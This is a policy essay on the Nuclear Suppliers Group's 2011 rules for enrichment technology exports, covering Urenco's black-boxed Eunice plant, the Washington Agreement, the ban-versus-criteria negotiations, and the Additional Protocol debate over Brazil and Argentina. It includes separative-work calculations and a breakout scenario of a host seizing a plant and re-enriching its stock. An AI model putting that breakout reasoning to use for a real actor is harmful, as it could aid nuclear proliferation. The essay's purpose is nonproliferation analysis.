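Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, is a well-documented example of a black box in operation. Paragraph 7 does not apply to it, because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state, and the governments involved settled the main terms almost two decades before the 2011 rules. But their agreements are public and set out in detail who may know what.

Power Magazine's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* puts the plant's capacity at 4.3 million separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, from 64 cascades. That is enough for about a third of US demand. The operator, Louisiana Energy Services, belongs entirely to Urenco and uses ETC's centrifuges, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Urenco USA describes its workforce as American. So Americans run the plant under an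 American licence, but its owner and the maker of its centrifuges are both European.

ETC's US subsidiary installs the centrifuges and has its own staff on site as contractors. Repair matters less than with most machinery, because a centrifuge is a sealed unit designed to run for years without maintenance, and operators generally shut off one that fails and keep the others running. A failed centrifuge is still sensitive, because anyone who opened it could study the parts.

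The first of three relevant agreements between governments was a preliminary one, signed in April 1990. In it, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands allowed Urenco to pass on the classified and proprietary information that the joint venture needed to obtain its US licences (FCDO, 1990). This was an early form of the regulatory exception in 7(b), but broader, because it expressly covered classified material.

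The Eunice plant still operates under an agreement of 24 July 1992, usually called the Washington Agreement and published in the Dutch treaty series as Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland en het Verenigd Koninkrijk* (1992). It limits the plant, its technology and its uranium to peaceful, non-explosive use. Classified information goes first to the NRC, by diplomatic bag or another secure route, and the NRC must protect it at least as well as the European governments do. Only people cleared by the NRC or by the European security agencies may see it. The US government may not use what it receives for any other purpose, commercial or otherwise, without written consent from all three European governments, and no one may transfer the technology to a country outside the agreement.

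Every centrifuge shipped to the Eunice plant in New Mexico carries classified information, as the Washington Agreement defines it. The agreement has an article on transferring such information to the United States, and its definition includes whatever is "incorporated in centrifuge equipment and components". McGoldrick, who describes the technology as "black-boxed", therefore goes too far in saying that no sensitive nuclear technology or restricted data passes to the United States. The US regulator sees some of the design, and the US government has promised not to exploit it. The protection depends partly on what Urenco and ETC withhold and partly on American good faith, which the European governments had reason to trust.

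The Washington Agreement also protects secrets in the other direction, which is less expected. Under US law, data generated at the plant can count as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets that the government may not freely share with foreigners, even with the foreigners who designed the machines. An annex to the agreement deals with this in several steps:

1. Urenco writes a guide to the classified data that it expects the plant to generate, based on its European plants and including rare failures. The US government reviews the guide and must accept it.
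2. Before data goes to Urenco, a reviewer approved by the NRC checks that it falls within the range in the guide.
3. If it does not, the reviewer holds it back, and the US government assesses whether it would tell Urenco anything new. Urenco gets a chance to show that it would not.
4. The NRC audits a random sample of what has gone to Urenco, every year or at some other regular interval.

The negotiators thought there was only a remote possibility that Urenco would learn anything from the plant. They also conceded that the review could not be complete, because Urenco's technical staff would be working inside the plant and would see things for themselves. People who work around any black box will likewise see things for themselves, whichever side is trying to keep the secret.

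NRC's *2019 Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2019) describes how, in 2018 or 2019, an employee of ETC's US subsidiary deliberately took a classified component from its authorised storage place and put it in a colleague's lunchbox. The colleague unknowingly drove home with it and found it the next morning. The NRC issued a violation notice in September 2019. There is no suggestion that anyone copied the component, but it left the site even though the person who moved it worked for the manufacturer's own subsidiary, in a country with strict security rules.

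The Washington Agreement came into force on 1 February 1995, according to a later nuclear agreement published by the UK Government (2018). It was to run for 30 years and then extend automatically for another 15 unless one side gave a year's notice. In June 2026 Urenco announced that it would add 2.1 million SWU at Eunice, with installation continuing until 2036, which suggests that neither side gave notice. Ending the agreement would not free the United States to copy the machines, because the clauses on peaceful use, retransfer and secrecy continue for as long as the technology stays in the country.

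The third agreement, signed in Paris in February 2011, covers later US plants that use ETC centrifuges and expressly excludes Eunice. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America and the Four Governments* (2012) adds France as a party and also restricts information sharing among the partners themselves. Data from a US plant may go to ETC, but ETC may not show it to French nationals if it would be new to Areva. Orano's planned plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would presumably come under this agreement. Power Magazine reports that the NRC is due to decide on the plant's licence by 30 April 2027.

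### How much of the work is done by 5%?

A black box leaves the host with a working plant, so it matters how far a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already gone towards weapon material. Separative work gives an answer. Engineers assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The work done by a plant is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

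SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

Here P, T and F are the kilograms of product, depleted leftovers (called tails) and feed. This example uses 1 kg of product at 90% uranium-235, natural feed at 0.711% and tails at 0.3%. The uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so the feed is (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or 218.2 kg, and the tails are 217.2 kg. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Calculated from unrounded figures, the sum is 1.76 + 1,253.80 − 1,062.63, or about 193 SWU.

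The same job can be split into two stages, the first enriching uranium to 5% and the second taking it from 5% to 90%. This calculation assumes that the second stage's tails come out at exactly the natural level, so the operator can feed them back into the first. The second stage then needs 20.8 kg of 5% uranium, returns 19.8 kg of natural-grade material, and takes 43.1 SWU. Producing the 20.8 kg in the first stage takes 149.9 SWU, at 7.2 SWU per kilogram. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

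| Uranium enriched to | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU spent so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218.2 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 20.8 kg | 149.9 | 78% |
| 10% | 9.6 kg | 166.1 | 86% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177.4 | 92% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 192.9 | 100% |

The early part takes most of the work because a plant has to process hundreds of kilograms of natural uranium to get about 21 kg at 5%, and after that it processes only the 21 kg. The exact shares depend on what happens to the second stage's tails. If the operator strips them down to 0.3% instead, the total work is the same, but 71% of it is done by the time the uranium reaches 5%, and 90% by the time it reaches 20%.

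Commercial enrichers use the same arithmetic. In September 2025, the NRC authorised the Eunice plant to enrich uranium up to 10%, and that December the plant produced uranium at 8.5%. Urenco points out that such material can feed a separate plant making fuel between 10% and 20%, which raises that plant's output.

Going by the table, a host could comply fully with the 20% limit in 7(a), build up a stock of uranium just under 20%, and have only 8% of the enrichment work left to do. The limit is more useful as a warning sign. Civil power reactors rarely need uranium enriched above 20%, so a country that exceeded the limit would find it hard to justify.

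The enrichment work needed for a bomb is also small compared with the capacity of a civil plant. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. That is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce from natural uranium but only 1,200 from uranium already enriched to 5%. A plant built to fuel a single large power reactor needs a capacity of about 100,000 SWU a year, so in theory it could do the 1,200 SWU in less than a week. In practice it would take longer, because cascades laid out for reactor fuel are inefficient at higher enrichment and the operator would need time to adapt them.

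### If the host takes over the plant

A host government that doesn't know how to build a centrifuge could still expel the inspectors and the supplier's technicians, break its promise under 7(a), and put its stock of reactor-grade uranium back through the machines it already has. The supplier could ask for its equipment back but would have no way to collect it. Paragraph 7 doesn't require the supplier to keep a way of shutting the plant down from outside.

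A host that seized a plant would face some practical difficulties. Its operators might never have rearranged a cascade, and they would have to learn without the manufacturer's help. They also could not replace machines that broke. Urenco's own expansion plans depend on centrifuges it has already arranged to buy, and the host could not place such orders. But the centrifuges are meant to run untouched for many years, so the host would have plenty of time, and it might need only a few months.

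Seizure would also weaken the protection against copying, because the host could then take its time dismantling the machines. Viski says that North Korea used its Soviet-supplied research reactor as a model for its own reactors, with the help of secret imports. A centrifuge would be harder to copy from a finished example, since it is easier to measure the parts than to work out how they were made. Copying would probably take years, while misusing the existing machines might take weeks.

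One response is to put the plant's site under international control. Germany proposed a Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project, in which a country would hand over a site to be run under IAEA authority and a supplier would install a black-boxed plant there. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges the black-box approach a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading sensitive information, but ranks the sanctuary itself among the more unrealistic proposals. Both judgments seem right. The host state's territory would still surround the sanctuary, and its army could seize the plant because the IAEA has no forces to defend it.

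The case for the black box is therefore that it limits how a host can cheat. Secret centrifuge plants are hard to find, but a host that cannot make centrifuges cannot use what it bought to build a secret plant. To get weapon material, it would have to use a plant that inspectors visit and whose location, size and normal output other governments already know. Those governments would probably find out quickly if it did. Whether they could act before the host had enough material would depend on the size of the plant and, above all, on how much enriched uranium the host had been allowed to keep beside it.

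## Why did the suppliers settle for criteria instead of a ban?

The 2011 rules were the American government's second choice. It first asked the other suppliers to ban sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it. After four years without agreement on a ban, the members argued for three more years about which conditions to adopt instead.

### Tarapur and the Khan network

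According to Viski, US officials first suggested changing the guidelines in 2001, after Russia sent 57 tons of fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under the safety exception. Most members thought that exception covered only an imminent radiological disaster. The Americans reasoned that a supplier might next stretch it to cover something more dangerous than fuel, so they proposed tighter rules for the most sensitive technology. Their concern about India had faded by 2006, when Russia used the exception again and the United States was working on its own nuclear deal with India.

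By then the A.Q. Khan network had given Washington a stronger motive. Khan, who had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. A week later President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any state without "full-scale, functioning" plants of its own. States that renounced the technology would get reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price. The U.S. government also told the other members that four parties to the NPT (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) had violated it over the previous 15 years in pursuit of secret enrichment or reprocessing.

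Bush's proposed ban did not fit the problem very well. McGoldrick points out that Khan's network was illegal and operated from a country outside the group, while the proposal restricted lawful sales by members. Since the 1970s, no member had sold the technology to a state that lacked it. A ban would not have stopped Khan, though it might have helped indirectly, because a newcomer caught trying to buy centrifuge parts could no longer have claimed to be preparing for a legal purchase.

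### Why almost everyone rejected the ban

Turkey later held up the agreement for two years, but it had no complaint at first. According to the US State Department's *Turkey Supportive of President's Non-Pro Proposals*, a Turkish foreign ministry official told the US embassy in March 2004 that the American proposals seemed reasonable. The official had also received some French ideas and thought they were compatible with the American ones.

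Most governments were less willing to accept a ban. The magazine Arms Control Today reported that the proposal failed to win support at the group's plenary in Göteborg in May 2004. Its article *No Consensus on Nuclear Supply Rules* reports that members rejected the ban again in Oslo in June 2005.

A ban was hard to pass because most of the group's members had no enrichment or reprocessing plants. In 2008 Wade Boese, in *U.S. Joins Others Seeking Nuclear Export Criteria*, counted 15 countries with such plants, including some that were not running. Only ten of them belonged to the group, which then had 45 members. The United States was therefore asking at least 35 governments to agree, by consensus, that nobody should ever sell them the technology.

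Some of those governments had commercial plans. Canada and South Africa mine uranium, and both were considering whether to enrich it before export to earn more from it. Others objected on principle, because the proposal would exclude a state that had fully complied with the NPT if it had not already built a plant. Taken alone, this criterion also favoured India and Pakistan, which had built plants outside the treaty, although they still did not meet the separate requirement for full-scope safeguards.

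American officials made matters worse. At an NPT meeting in 2004 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, said "The Treaty provides no right to such sensitive nuclear technologies." A later US programme, the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, divided the world into "fuel-cycle states" and "reactor states". In 2006 Congress made nuclear trade with India conditional on India's support for keeping the technology from states without full-scale plants. India, which had refused to join the NPT, would thus help to withhold the technology from countries that had joined.

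Ellen Tauscher, who held a similar post to Bolton's under President Obama, said in 2010 that the campaign had "increased demand" for the technology by making the suppliers look like a cartel. That is plausible if demand means wanting to keep the option of acquiring it. The proposed ban mostly gave governments a reason to defend a right that few of them planned to use. In 2011 McGoldrick could name only South Korea as a country that lacked the technology and was actively seeking it.

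A temporary ban proved much easier to accept than a permanent one. Boese reports that each year from 2004, the leaders of the Group of Eight (G8), which included Canada, endorsed a one-year moratorium on new transfers. Canada could agree to wait another year without conceding that it would never qualify.

### The French criteria and the American reversal

France proposed in 2004 that suppliers judge each buyer by its record and commitments. McGoldrick writes that the French plan set minimum conditions much like those the group eventually adopted, such as NPT membership, inspections, export controls and physical protection. Suppliers would also consider whether a sale might harm the buyer's stability and security, and whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the technology.

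Canada offered its own version some months later, and the members used it as their working draft for several years. According to Viski, it included provisions that the buyer should have an acceptable reason for the import and should work closely with its suppliers to build and maintain the plant. The first provision is odd coming from Canada, which McGoldrick names among the opponents of a test of the buyer's reasons. Canada may have kept France's wording to keep the talks moving.

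Governments that had rejected the ban liked criteria because they could expect to meet them. The United States thought the drafts too lax and resisted them until 2008. It did compromise on fuel guarantees, no longer asking states to renounce enrichment and opening the guarantees to any state without a plant.

In the spring of 2008 the Bush administration dropped the ban and presented its own criteria at a meeting in Vienna on 21 and 22 April. It kept much of the existing draft and added three conditions:

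- Suppliers would sell the technology only as a black box.
- They would take into account whether a sale might lead other countries in the region to want the same thing, or cause instability there.
- They would not sell to countries that had already promised to do without enrichment and reprocessing.

Canada objected to the first condition, several members (most stubbornly Turkey) to the second, and South Korea to the third. Except for the Netherlands, which already had an enrichment plant, each objector was a country that the condition might one day hurt.

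### Canada and the black box

Canada wanted to be able to buy centrifuges, improve them and compete with the established enrichers. Under the black-box condition, it would have depended on the manufacturer for every better machine. According to Boese, Canadian officials also argued that the condition conflicted with the NPT's provision on peaceful technology.

The commercial worry was overstated, because a buyer of black-box centrifuges can sell enrichment without making the machines, as Areva planned to do with ETC's. The worry still had some basis, because Areva owned half of ETC and so shared in the profits from better designs, and an ordinary customer would not share in them.

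Another problem with Canada's request was that improving a centrifuge takes the same knowledge as copying it, so no contract could have allowed Canada to learn how to do one without the other. Few governments feared that Canada would build a bomb, but an exception for trustworthy buyers would have required the group to say which buyers it trusted, and the members were already arguing about that.

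At the Berlin plenary in May 2008, Canada proposed that suppliers should only have to consider a black box or a turnkey plant when selling to a country in good standing. The United States refused. The two governments worked around the dispute within weeks, just before G8 officials met in Kyoto on 5 June. The U.S. State Department's *G8 NPDG Considers Nonproliferation Statement* (2008) contains their draft for that summer's G8 summit. Under the draft, transfers to additional states over the next year would be subject to conditions that "do not permit or enable replication of the facilities".

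The draft permitted sales that the moratorium had ruled out, as long as the buyer could not copy the plant. Most delegations welcomed it. The European Union's representative worried that even this restriction might conflict with the rules of Euratom, the European nuclear community. This surprised colleagues who remembered the EU accepting stricter language in earlier years.

In the wider group, the United States and Canada agreed to apply the black-box rule to existing technologies and leave more room for cooperation on new ones. Canada gave up the chance to buy and improve today's centrifuges but could still help develop a technology to replace them. It had a direct interest in one candidate, a laser enrichment process called SILEX, through Cameco, a Canadian uranium company that became a part-owner of the American venture set up to use it.

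### South Korea's promise to the North

In January 1992 North and South Korea jointly declared that neither would possess reprocessing or enrichment facilities. North Korea broke the promise. South Korea, which hoped to become a major nuclear exporter, did not want the suppliers' rules to require it to keep its own.

By November 2008 the Americans had softened their condition. Under the version in the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), a paper for South Korean officials, suppliers only had to consider whether a sale was "consistent with existing domestic and international obligations related to enrichment or reprocessing". The paper stressed that this was one factor among many. In it, the State Department also reminded Seoul that all six governments negotiating over North Korea's programme had endorsed the 1992 declaration in 2005, and warned that the South Korean position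 could damage those talks. As an inducement, Washington offered to continue joint research on pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt to reprocess fuel.

South Korea could reasonably argue that a promise between two parties loses its force when one breaks it. But Seoul had not withdrawn from the declaration and was asking the North to honour it. While those negotiations could still succeed, the United States had the better argument, because Seoul could hardly press the North to dismantle its plants while reserving the right to buy some. Seoul's case grew stronger in late 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

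The United States gave way anyway. It had sent the paper on 5 November and asked for an answer within a week. The draft of 20 November dropped the criterion, although suppliers could still count the 1992 declaration against South Korea. The omission also benefits any other country that makes such a promise and later changes its mind, because suppliers don't have to ask about it.

### The Netherlands and good standing

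Dutch officials argued that a country in good non-proliferation standing was entitled to the benefits of nuclear energy, including enrichment and reprocessing. They would accept criteria about a buyer's conduct, such as compliance with its safeguards agreement, but opposed what they called negative criteria, which would let a supplier refuse a country that had done nothing wrong. South Africa took a similar view, and Canada joined the Dutch in opposing the test of the buyer's reasons, which the United States wanted to make mandatory.

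Good standing is a weak safeguard on its own because it is judged on a country's known past conduct. Iraq, Libya and Iran were all NPT parties with safeguards agreements while they did secret nuclear work, and a supplier applying the Dutch test before they were exposed would have found no reason to refuse them. The Additional Protocol makes such work harder to hide, but a country can also buy a plant in good faith and change its policy ten years later.

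The Dutch had a better case on the buyer's reasons than the Americans acknowledged. The French wording required a rationale "in support of civil nuclear power generation programs", which a strict supplier could take to mean the buyer's own reactors. The Netherlands has one power reactor and a large enrichment plant that serves foreign customers. Canada's reactors run on natural uranium and need no enrichment. Both countries had sound commercial reasons to enrich uranium for others, but they would have failed a test centred on domestic demand.

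The Netherlands gave up little by taking its position. As one of the three governments that oversee Urenco, it would have had a say in any sale of the company's centrifuges, whatever the group decided.

### The clean text and the G8

The draft of 20 November 2008 became known as the clean text because none of its wording was still in brackets, which usually mark disputed text. It had seven mandatory criteria, which negotiators called objective. Six remain in the final rules with small changes. The seventh concerned the Additional Protocol, which Argentina, Brazil and South Africa resisted.

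Paragraph 6(b) of the draft contained the subjective criteria. Suppliers were to "exercise vigilance" about peaceful purposes and "should consider" other factors, such as the buyer's rationale, the effect of the sale on the buyer's own stability and security, and "general conditions of stability and security". The draft no longer explicitly mentioned the American idea that a sale might stimulate demand among neighbours, but the last of these factors was broad enough to cover it.

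Not everyone in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on the draft, although it had no brackets marking disputed wording. While the group kept arguing, the G8 decided in July 2009 to apply the draft for a year, and it renewed the pledge in 2010. China, Argentina and Brazil were outside the G8, but McGoldrick notes that the pledge covered the main holders of enrichment technology. The Netherlands was not a G8 member either, but Britain and Germany, its partners in the enrichment company Urenco, were.

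McGoldrick suggests that this pledge may have mattered more in practice than a new guideline from the whole group. That seems right for the short term, since a rule on sales affects only countries with something to sell. The pledge also meant that the objectors were delaying a text that the most important suppliers already applied. But it had two drawbacks as a permanent solution: it expired every year, and a rule made by eight rich countries would have looked even more like the work of a cartel.

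### Turkey and its neighbours

In November 2008 Turkish officials told American diplomats that the group should not "victimize" a country because its neighbours were "problematic", according to a US cable cited by Viski. Turkey borders Iran, Iraq and Syria, and it feared that suppliers would call its region unstable and refuse it transfers however well it behaved. At the Budapest plenary in June 2009 it said it would accept the objective criteria but none of the subjective ones. It also opposed the black box. The members agreed only "to continue to work to strengthen" the guidelines, according to *Accord on New Rules Eludes Nuclear Suppliers* in Arms Control Today.

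Turkey held to its position at the June 2010 meeting in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) described the result as an impasse caused by Turkey's objections. India welcomed the delay because the clean text would have excluded it. McGoldrick reports that before the meeting, Indian officials had lobbied Russia, France and Germany to put off a decision.

Turkey was right, in one sense, that the regional test was unfair. A government can sign a protocol or improve its export controls, but it cannot change its location, so the test may give it no way to qualify. The countries most worried about losing foreign fuel may also be those in troubled regions.

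But a supplier can refuse a buyer without blaming it. Even if Turkey never misused an enrichment plant, the plant might lead another country in the region to want one, and that would be a drawback of the sale. As a member, Turkey had already accepted the older provision on consulting about conflict and instability. It was really objecting to turning a subject for consultation into a factor that suppliers had to consider before every sale.

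The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that Turkey lacked the infrastructure to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel but refused to rule out acquiring enrichment technology later. A supplier thinking only about Turkey would therefore have given up little by satisfying it. But the other members could not remove the regional test for Turkey alone, and removing it also helped buyers whose intentions were less clear.

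### What changed by Noordwijk

Turkey dropped its objection in early 2011, after negotiators deleted the criteria it disliked. South Africa, the last holdout, agreed during the plenary at Noordwijk in the Netherlands that June. The group announced only that it had strengthened its guidelines and did not release the wording. Arms Control Today's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* drew on a copy the magazine had obtained.

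Shortly before the meeting, McGoldrick wrote that Turkey seemed ready to accept the clean text with "a few minor modifications". Comparing the 2008 draft with the adopted text suggests the changes were larger than that.

| Subject | Clean text, November 2008 | Adopted text, June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's reasons and region | Suppliers "should consider" them | Suppliers weigh any relevant factors "at their national discretion" |
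| Additional Protocol | One of the mandatory criteria, with a regional alternative | A separate condition on suppliers, with a vaguer exception |
| Serious safeguards breach | Counts if it is in any Secretariat report to the IAEA Board | Counts if the report is under the Board's consideration |
| Laser enrichment | Named among the black-box technologies | Outside the black-box rule until partners are about to deploy a prototype |
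| Special arrangements for new technology | The group decides | Suppliers consult the group |
| Partners in a joint enrichment enterprise | No standing exemption | May share enabling technology |
| Buyers that meet the criteria | No statement about eligibility | "Eligible for transfers" of enrichment technology |

Under the new wording on breaches, which the IAEA's later editions keep, an old report no longer counts against a country indefinitely. Several other changes loosened the controls on technology. The clean text would have let any member block the arrangements proposed for a new enrichment process. With consultation, the other members can give their views on the arrangements but cannot block them.

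The members have not published their reasons for taking lasers off the list. McGoldrick's possible explanation is that a SILEX plant may be hard to supply as a black box because its operators have to tend the lasers constantly. The exemption for partners would suit Spain and Switzerland, which had argued that they should have access to Urenco's centrifuge technology if they ever joined the company.

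So between 2009 and 2011 the G8 governments had promised to follow a stricter text than the one the whole group adopted. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* welcomed the new rules as allowing transfers only to countries that comply with their obligations and meet agreed standards of safeguards, safety and security. It did not mention regional stability, the buyer's reasons or the black box, although the United States had pushed for all three.

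### Did deleting the subjective criteria matter?

Hibbs argued in July 2011 that the deletion would have "no effect in substance" because suppliers kept their discretion. A government that would have refused Turkey because of its region under the clean text could still do so under the adopted text.

That is correct for a supplier that wants to refuse, but the deletion gave more freedom to a supplier that wants to sell. Under the clean text, such a supplier "should consider" whether the buyer had a credible reason and how the sale might affect stability. It could have reached a convenient answer, but ignoring the question would have departed from the guidelines. Under the adopted text, it may consider both factors or decide that neither is relevant. This change matters most for the least cautious suppliers, because common rules are most needed for them.

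Other members can still raise the regional question when a supplier consults them. The test of the buyer's reasons was weakened more. Another member can still ask why a country with two reactors wants an enrichment plant, but it has to base the question on the general requirement that the plant be for peaceful purposes, and an uneconomic plant may still meet that requirement.

Hibbs's argument also does not address the sentence on eligibility, which is absent from the clean text. McGoldrick had warned that even the clean text could give a willing seller a "rationalization" that the old language of restraint did not, since the seller could point to a list and say that its customer had met it. He thought a list of objective criteria alone would let a buyer that wanted to keep a weapons option open make the same argument. The adopted text shortened the list of factors to consider and added that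 those who meet it are eligible.

The deletion also means that a supplier takes more of the blame for refusing a sale. It could have told a disappointed buyer that the clean text required it to consider regional stability. Now it has to present the same refusal as its own national choice, which strains its relations with the buyer and perhaps hurts its chances of selling reactors there. A government that fears these consequences may find it easier to approve the sale.

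## Does a recipient need an Additional Protocol?

South Africa was the last member to accept the 2011 rules, and its objection concerned inspection. The United States and its supporters wanted any buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology to have an Additional Protocol, the voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear work. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had opposed this condition since the negotiations began, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The members put their compromise in paragraph 6(c) and have disagreed about its meaning ever since.

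Suppliers should approve a sale "only when" the buyer's country has both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. The same sentence also allows a sale if the buyer, "pending this, is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These agreements can include a regional arrangement for nuclear accounting and control that the IAEA Board has approved. The members had in mind the system that Argentina and Brazil share.

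### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Until the 1990s, other governments suspected both countries of working on nuclear weapons. In July 1991 the two signed an agreement in Guadalajara. According to NTI's summary, they agreed to use their nuclear material and plants only for peaceful purposes. They set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which keeps a common set of accounts of nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

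That December the two countries and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA. *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) covers "all nuclear material in all nuclear activities" in both countries. It therefore serves as their comprehensive safeguards agreement, although neither had joined the NPT when the agreement took effect in March 1994. The IAEA makes its own measurements rather than simply accepting ABACC's findings, but it takes "due account" of how well the joint system works.

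Inspection by a former rival is valuable because Argentine specialists know the region's nuclear industry, and Argentina would be among the first countries to suffer if Brazil built a bomb. But the two governments are now close, and either might hesitate to embarrass the other over a suspicion it could not prove.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A country that buys centrifuges might try to use what it learns from them to build a secret plant. The most relevant question about ABACC is therefore whether it helps inspectors find such a plant.

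Under the Quadripartite Agreement, IAEA inspectors on routine visits have access only to the records and to "strategic points" specified in advance. They give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. An enrichment plant making ordinary reactor fuel would normally get a week's notice, though the IAEA may also make some routine inspections unannounced.

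To look anywhere else, the IAEA generally needs a special inspection. It can seek one if it considers the information from ABACC inadequate, including ABACC's explanations. The procedure has several steps:

1. The IAEA consults ABACC and the country concerned.
2. It may then obtain access to additional places or information "in agreement with" both of them.
3. If they disagree about whether it needs the access, the matter goes to the agreement's procedures for settling disputes.
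4. If the need is urgent, the IAEA Board can call on the country or ABACC to act without delay.

Most of this follows the standard safeguards agreement for NPT members and shares its weakness. Asking for a special inspection comes close to accusing a government of cheating, and the consultations would give a guilty government time to remove the evidence.

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA complementary access, an option between a routine visit and a special inspection. *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, a November 2012 paper by David Jonas, John Carlson and Richard Goorevich, explains that inspectors can use it to request access to undeclared locations and take environmental samples there. Jonas had been general counsel of the US nuclear security agency, Carlson had run Australia's safeguards office, and Goorevich chaired the NSG's Consultative Group, though they wrote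 in a personal capacity.

| | Quadripartite Agreement, with ABACC | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Checking that declared material has not gone missing | Finding material or work that the country has not declared |
| Normal access | Records and strategic points | Also places without declared nuclear material |
| Normal notice | 24 hours or a week, with some unannounced visits | 24 hours, or two hours for another part of a site that inspectors are already visiting |
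| A suspected secret site | Special inspection, after consultation | Complementary access, including environmental sampling |
| What the IAEA can conclude each year | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, if the evidence supports it |

The last row shows the practical consequence. Jonas and colleagues point out that the IAEA reaches only the narrower conclusion for Argentina and Brazil, as it does for any other country with comprehensive safeguards and no protocol. ABACC's inspectors check the same declared material as the IAEA's, which should make the accounts more reliable. But a second check of declared material does not reveal an undeclared workshop elsewhere, so on this point the case for the protocol is hard to rebut.

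### Why Brazil and Argentina refused

Brazil has given several reasons for refusing a protocol. According to Viski, Brazil complained that protocols place more intrusive requirements on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states neglect their promise to disarm. Brazil also expected extra costs and regulations that would hold back its nuclear industry. Pretorius (2013), in *Nuclear Politics of Denial*, adds that Brazilian officials considered the protocol superfluous because Brazil's constitution and treaties already bar it from developing nuclear weapons, and that some called it a form of industrial espionage by developed states.

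The complaint about disarmament raises a serious issue of fairness, but it does not help a supplier judge whether Brazil has a secret plant. Inspections exist to check promises like those in Brazil's constitution and treaties. The fear of espionage is a stronger argument, since inspectors could learn something useful about commercial technology. However, a country with a protocol can arrange "managed access" to hide sensitive designs.

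The military reason may matter most. According to Hibbs, officials in Brazil's defence ministry led the opposition for reasons of defence posture. Brazil's navy has long planned a nuclear-powered submarine, and the Quadripartite Agreement already allows for one. Under Article 13, a country may suspend normal safeguards procedures on nuclear material while using it for propulsion. The country must tell the IAEA, report the material's total quantity and composition, and make clear that it will not use the material in explosives. Its arrangement with the IAEA must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge" of the activity.

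An Additional Protocol would leave Article 13 in place, but Brazil would have to declare more of its fuel-cycle research, and inspectors would have new grounds for asking to visit buildings that the navy might prefer to keep closed. A navy can have good military reasons for secrecy, but that secrecy is a problem for suppliers because military sites closed to inspectors are also where a government could most easily hide a weapons programme.

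Argentina had "no real problems" with signing a protocol, Hibbs wrote in 2011, but held back out of consideration for its relationship with Brazil. Pretorius suggests that both countries may also have been reluctant because they would have to disclose stocks of high-level radioactive waste, which could reveal undeclared work from before the 1990s. This would probably be more embarrassing than incriminating, because Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995 and Brazil until 1998. Both explanations could be true of Argentina, but Hibbs's implies that it would sign if Brazil did.

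### The exception in the clean text

In February 2004, President Bush proposed a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales, and also that only countries with an Additional Protocol be allowed to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. The suppliers did not adopt that wider condition, but by November 2008 the negotiators had included the protocol in the clean text as a mandatory criterion for enrichment and reprocessing transfers.

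Under that draft, a country needed comprehensive safeguards and either an Additional Protocol or a regional arrangement that "operates to achieve the same objective". Only two regional arrangements existed, Euratom for the European Union and another for Argentina and Brazil. Euratom already had a protocol, so the exception could help only Argentina and Brazil. According to Pretorius, the two countries in return dropped their objection to requiring a protocol from everyone else.

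Some members and IAEA officials objected that the wording treated ABACC and the protocol as equivalent. They also feared that a blanket exemption would make it harder to persuade other countries to sign protocols. The UN Security Council had strengthened their case in 2009, when it called on all states to bring a protocol into force and described protocols as "essential elements" of the safeguards system.

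The clean text might not have worked for the countries it was meant to help. In May 2011 the Carnegie Endowment argued that a regional arrangement could achieve the protocol's objective only if it gave the IAEA the same access and tools as the protocol, which ABACC did not. A supplier could have applied the phrase literally and refused Brazil. The negotiators evidently intended a looser meaning, but the draft left suppliers to settle the dispute.

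### South Africa's objection

Some observers found South Africa's opposition to this condition odd. The country had brought its own Additional Protocol into force in 2002, so the condition would not have blocked transfers to it. Its ambassador, Abdul Minty, also told the 2010 NPT review conference that the protocol was "an indispensable instrument" for checking that a country had no undeclared material.

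South African officials first explained their position as a matter of principle. A protocol is a voluntary agreement between a country and the IAEA, and they thought the suppliers should not make it a condition of trade. According to a January 2009 US cable that Viski cites, South Africa wanted to protect the group from action "that can be viewed as discriminatory".

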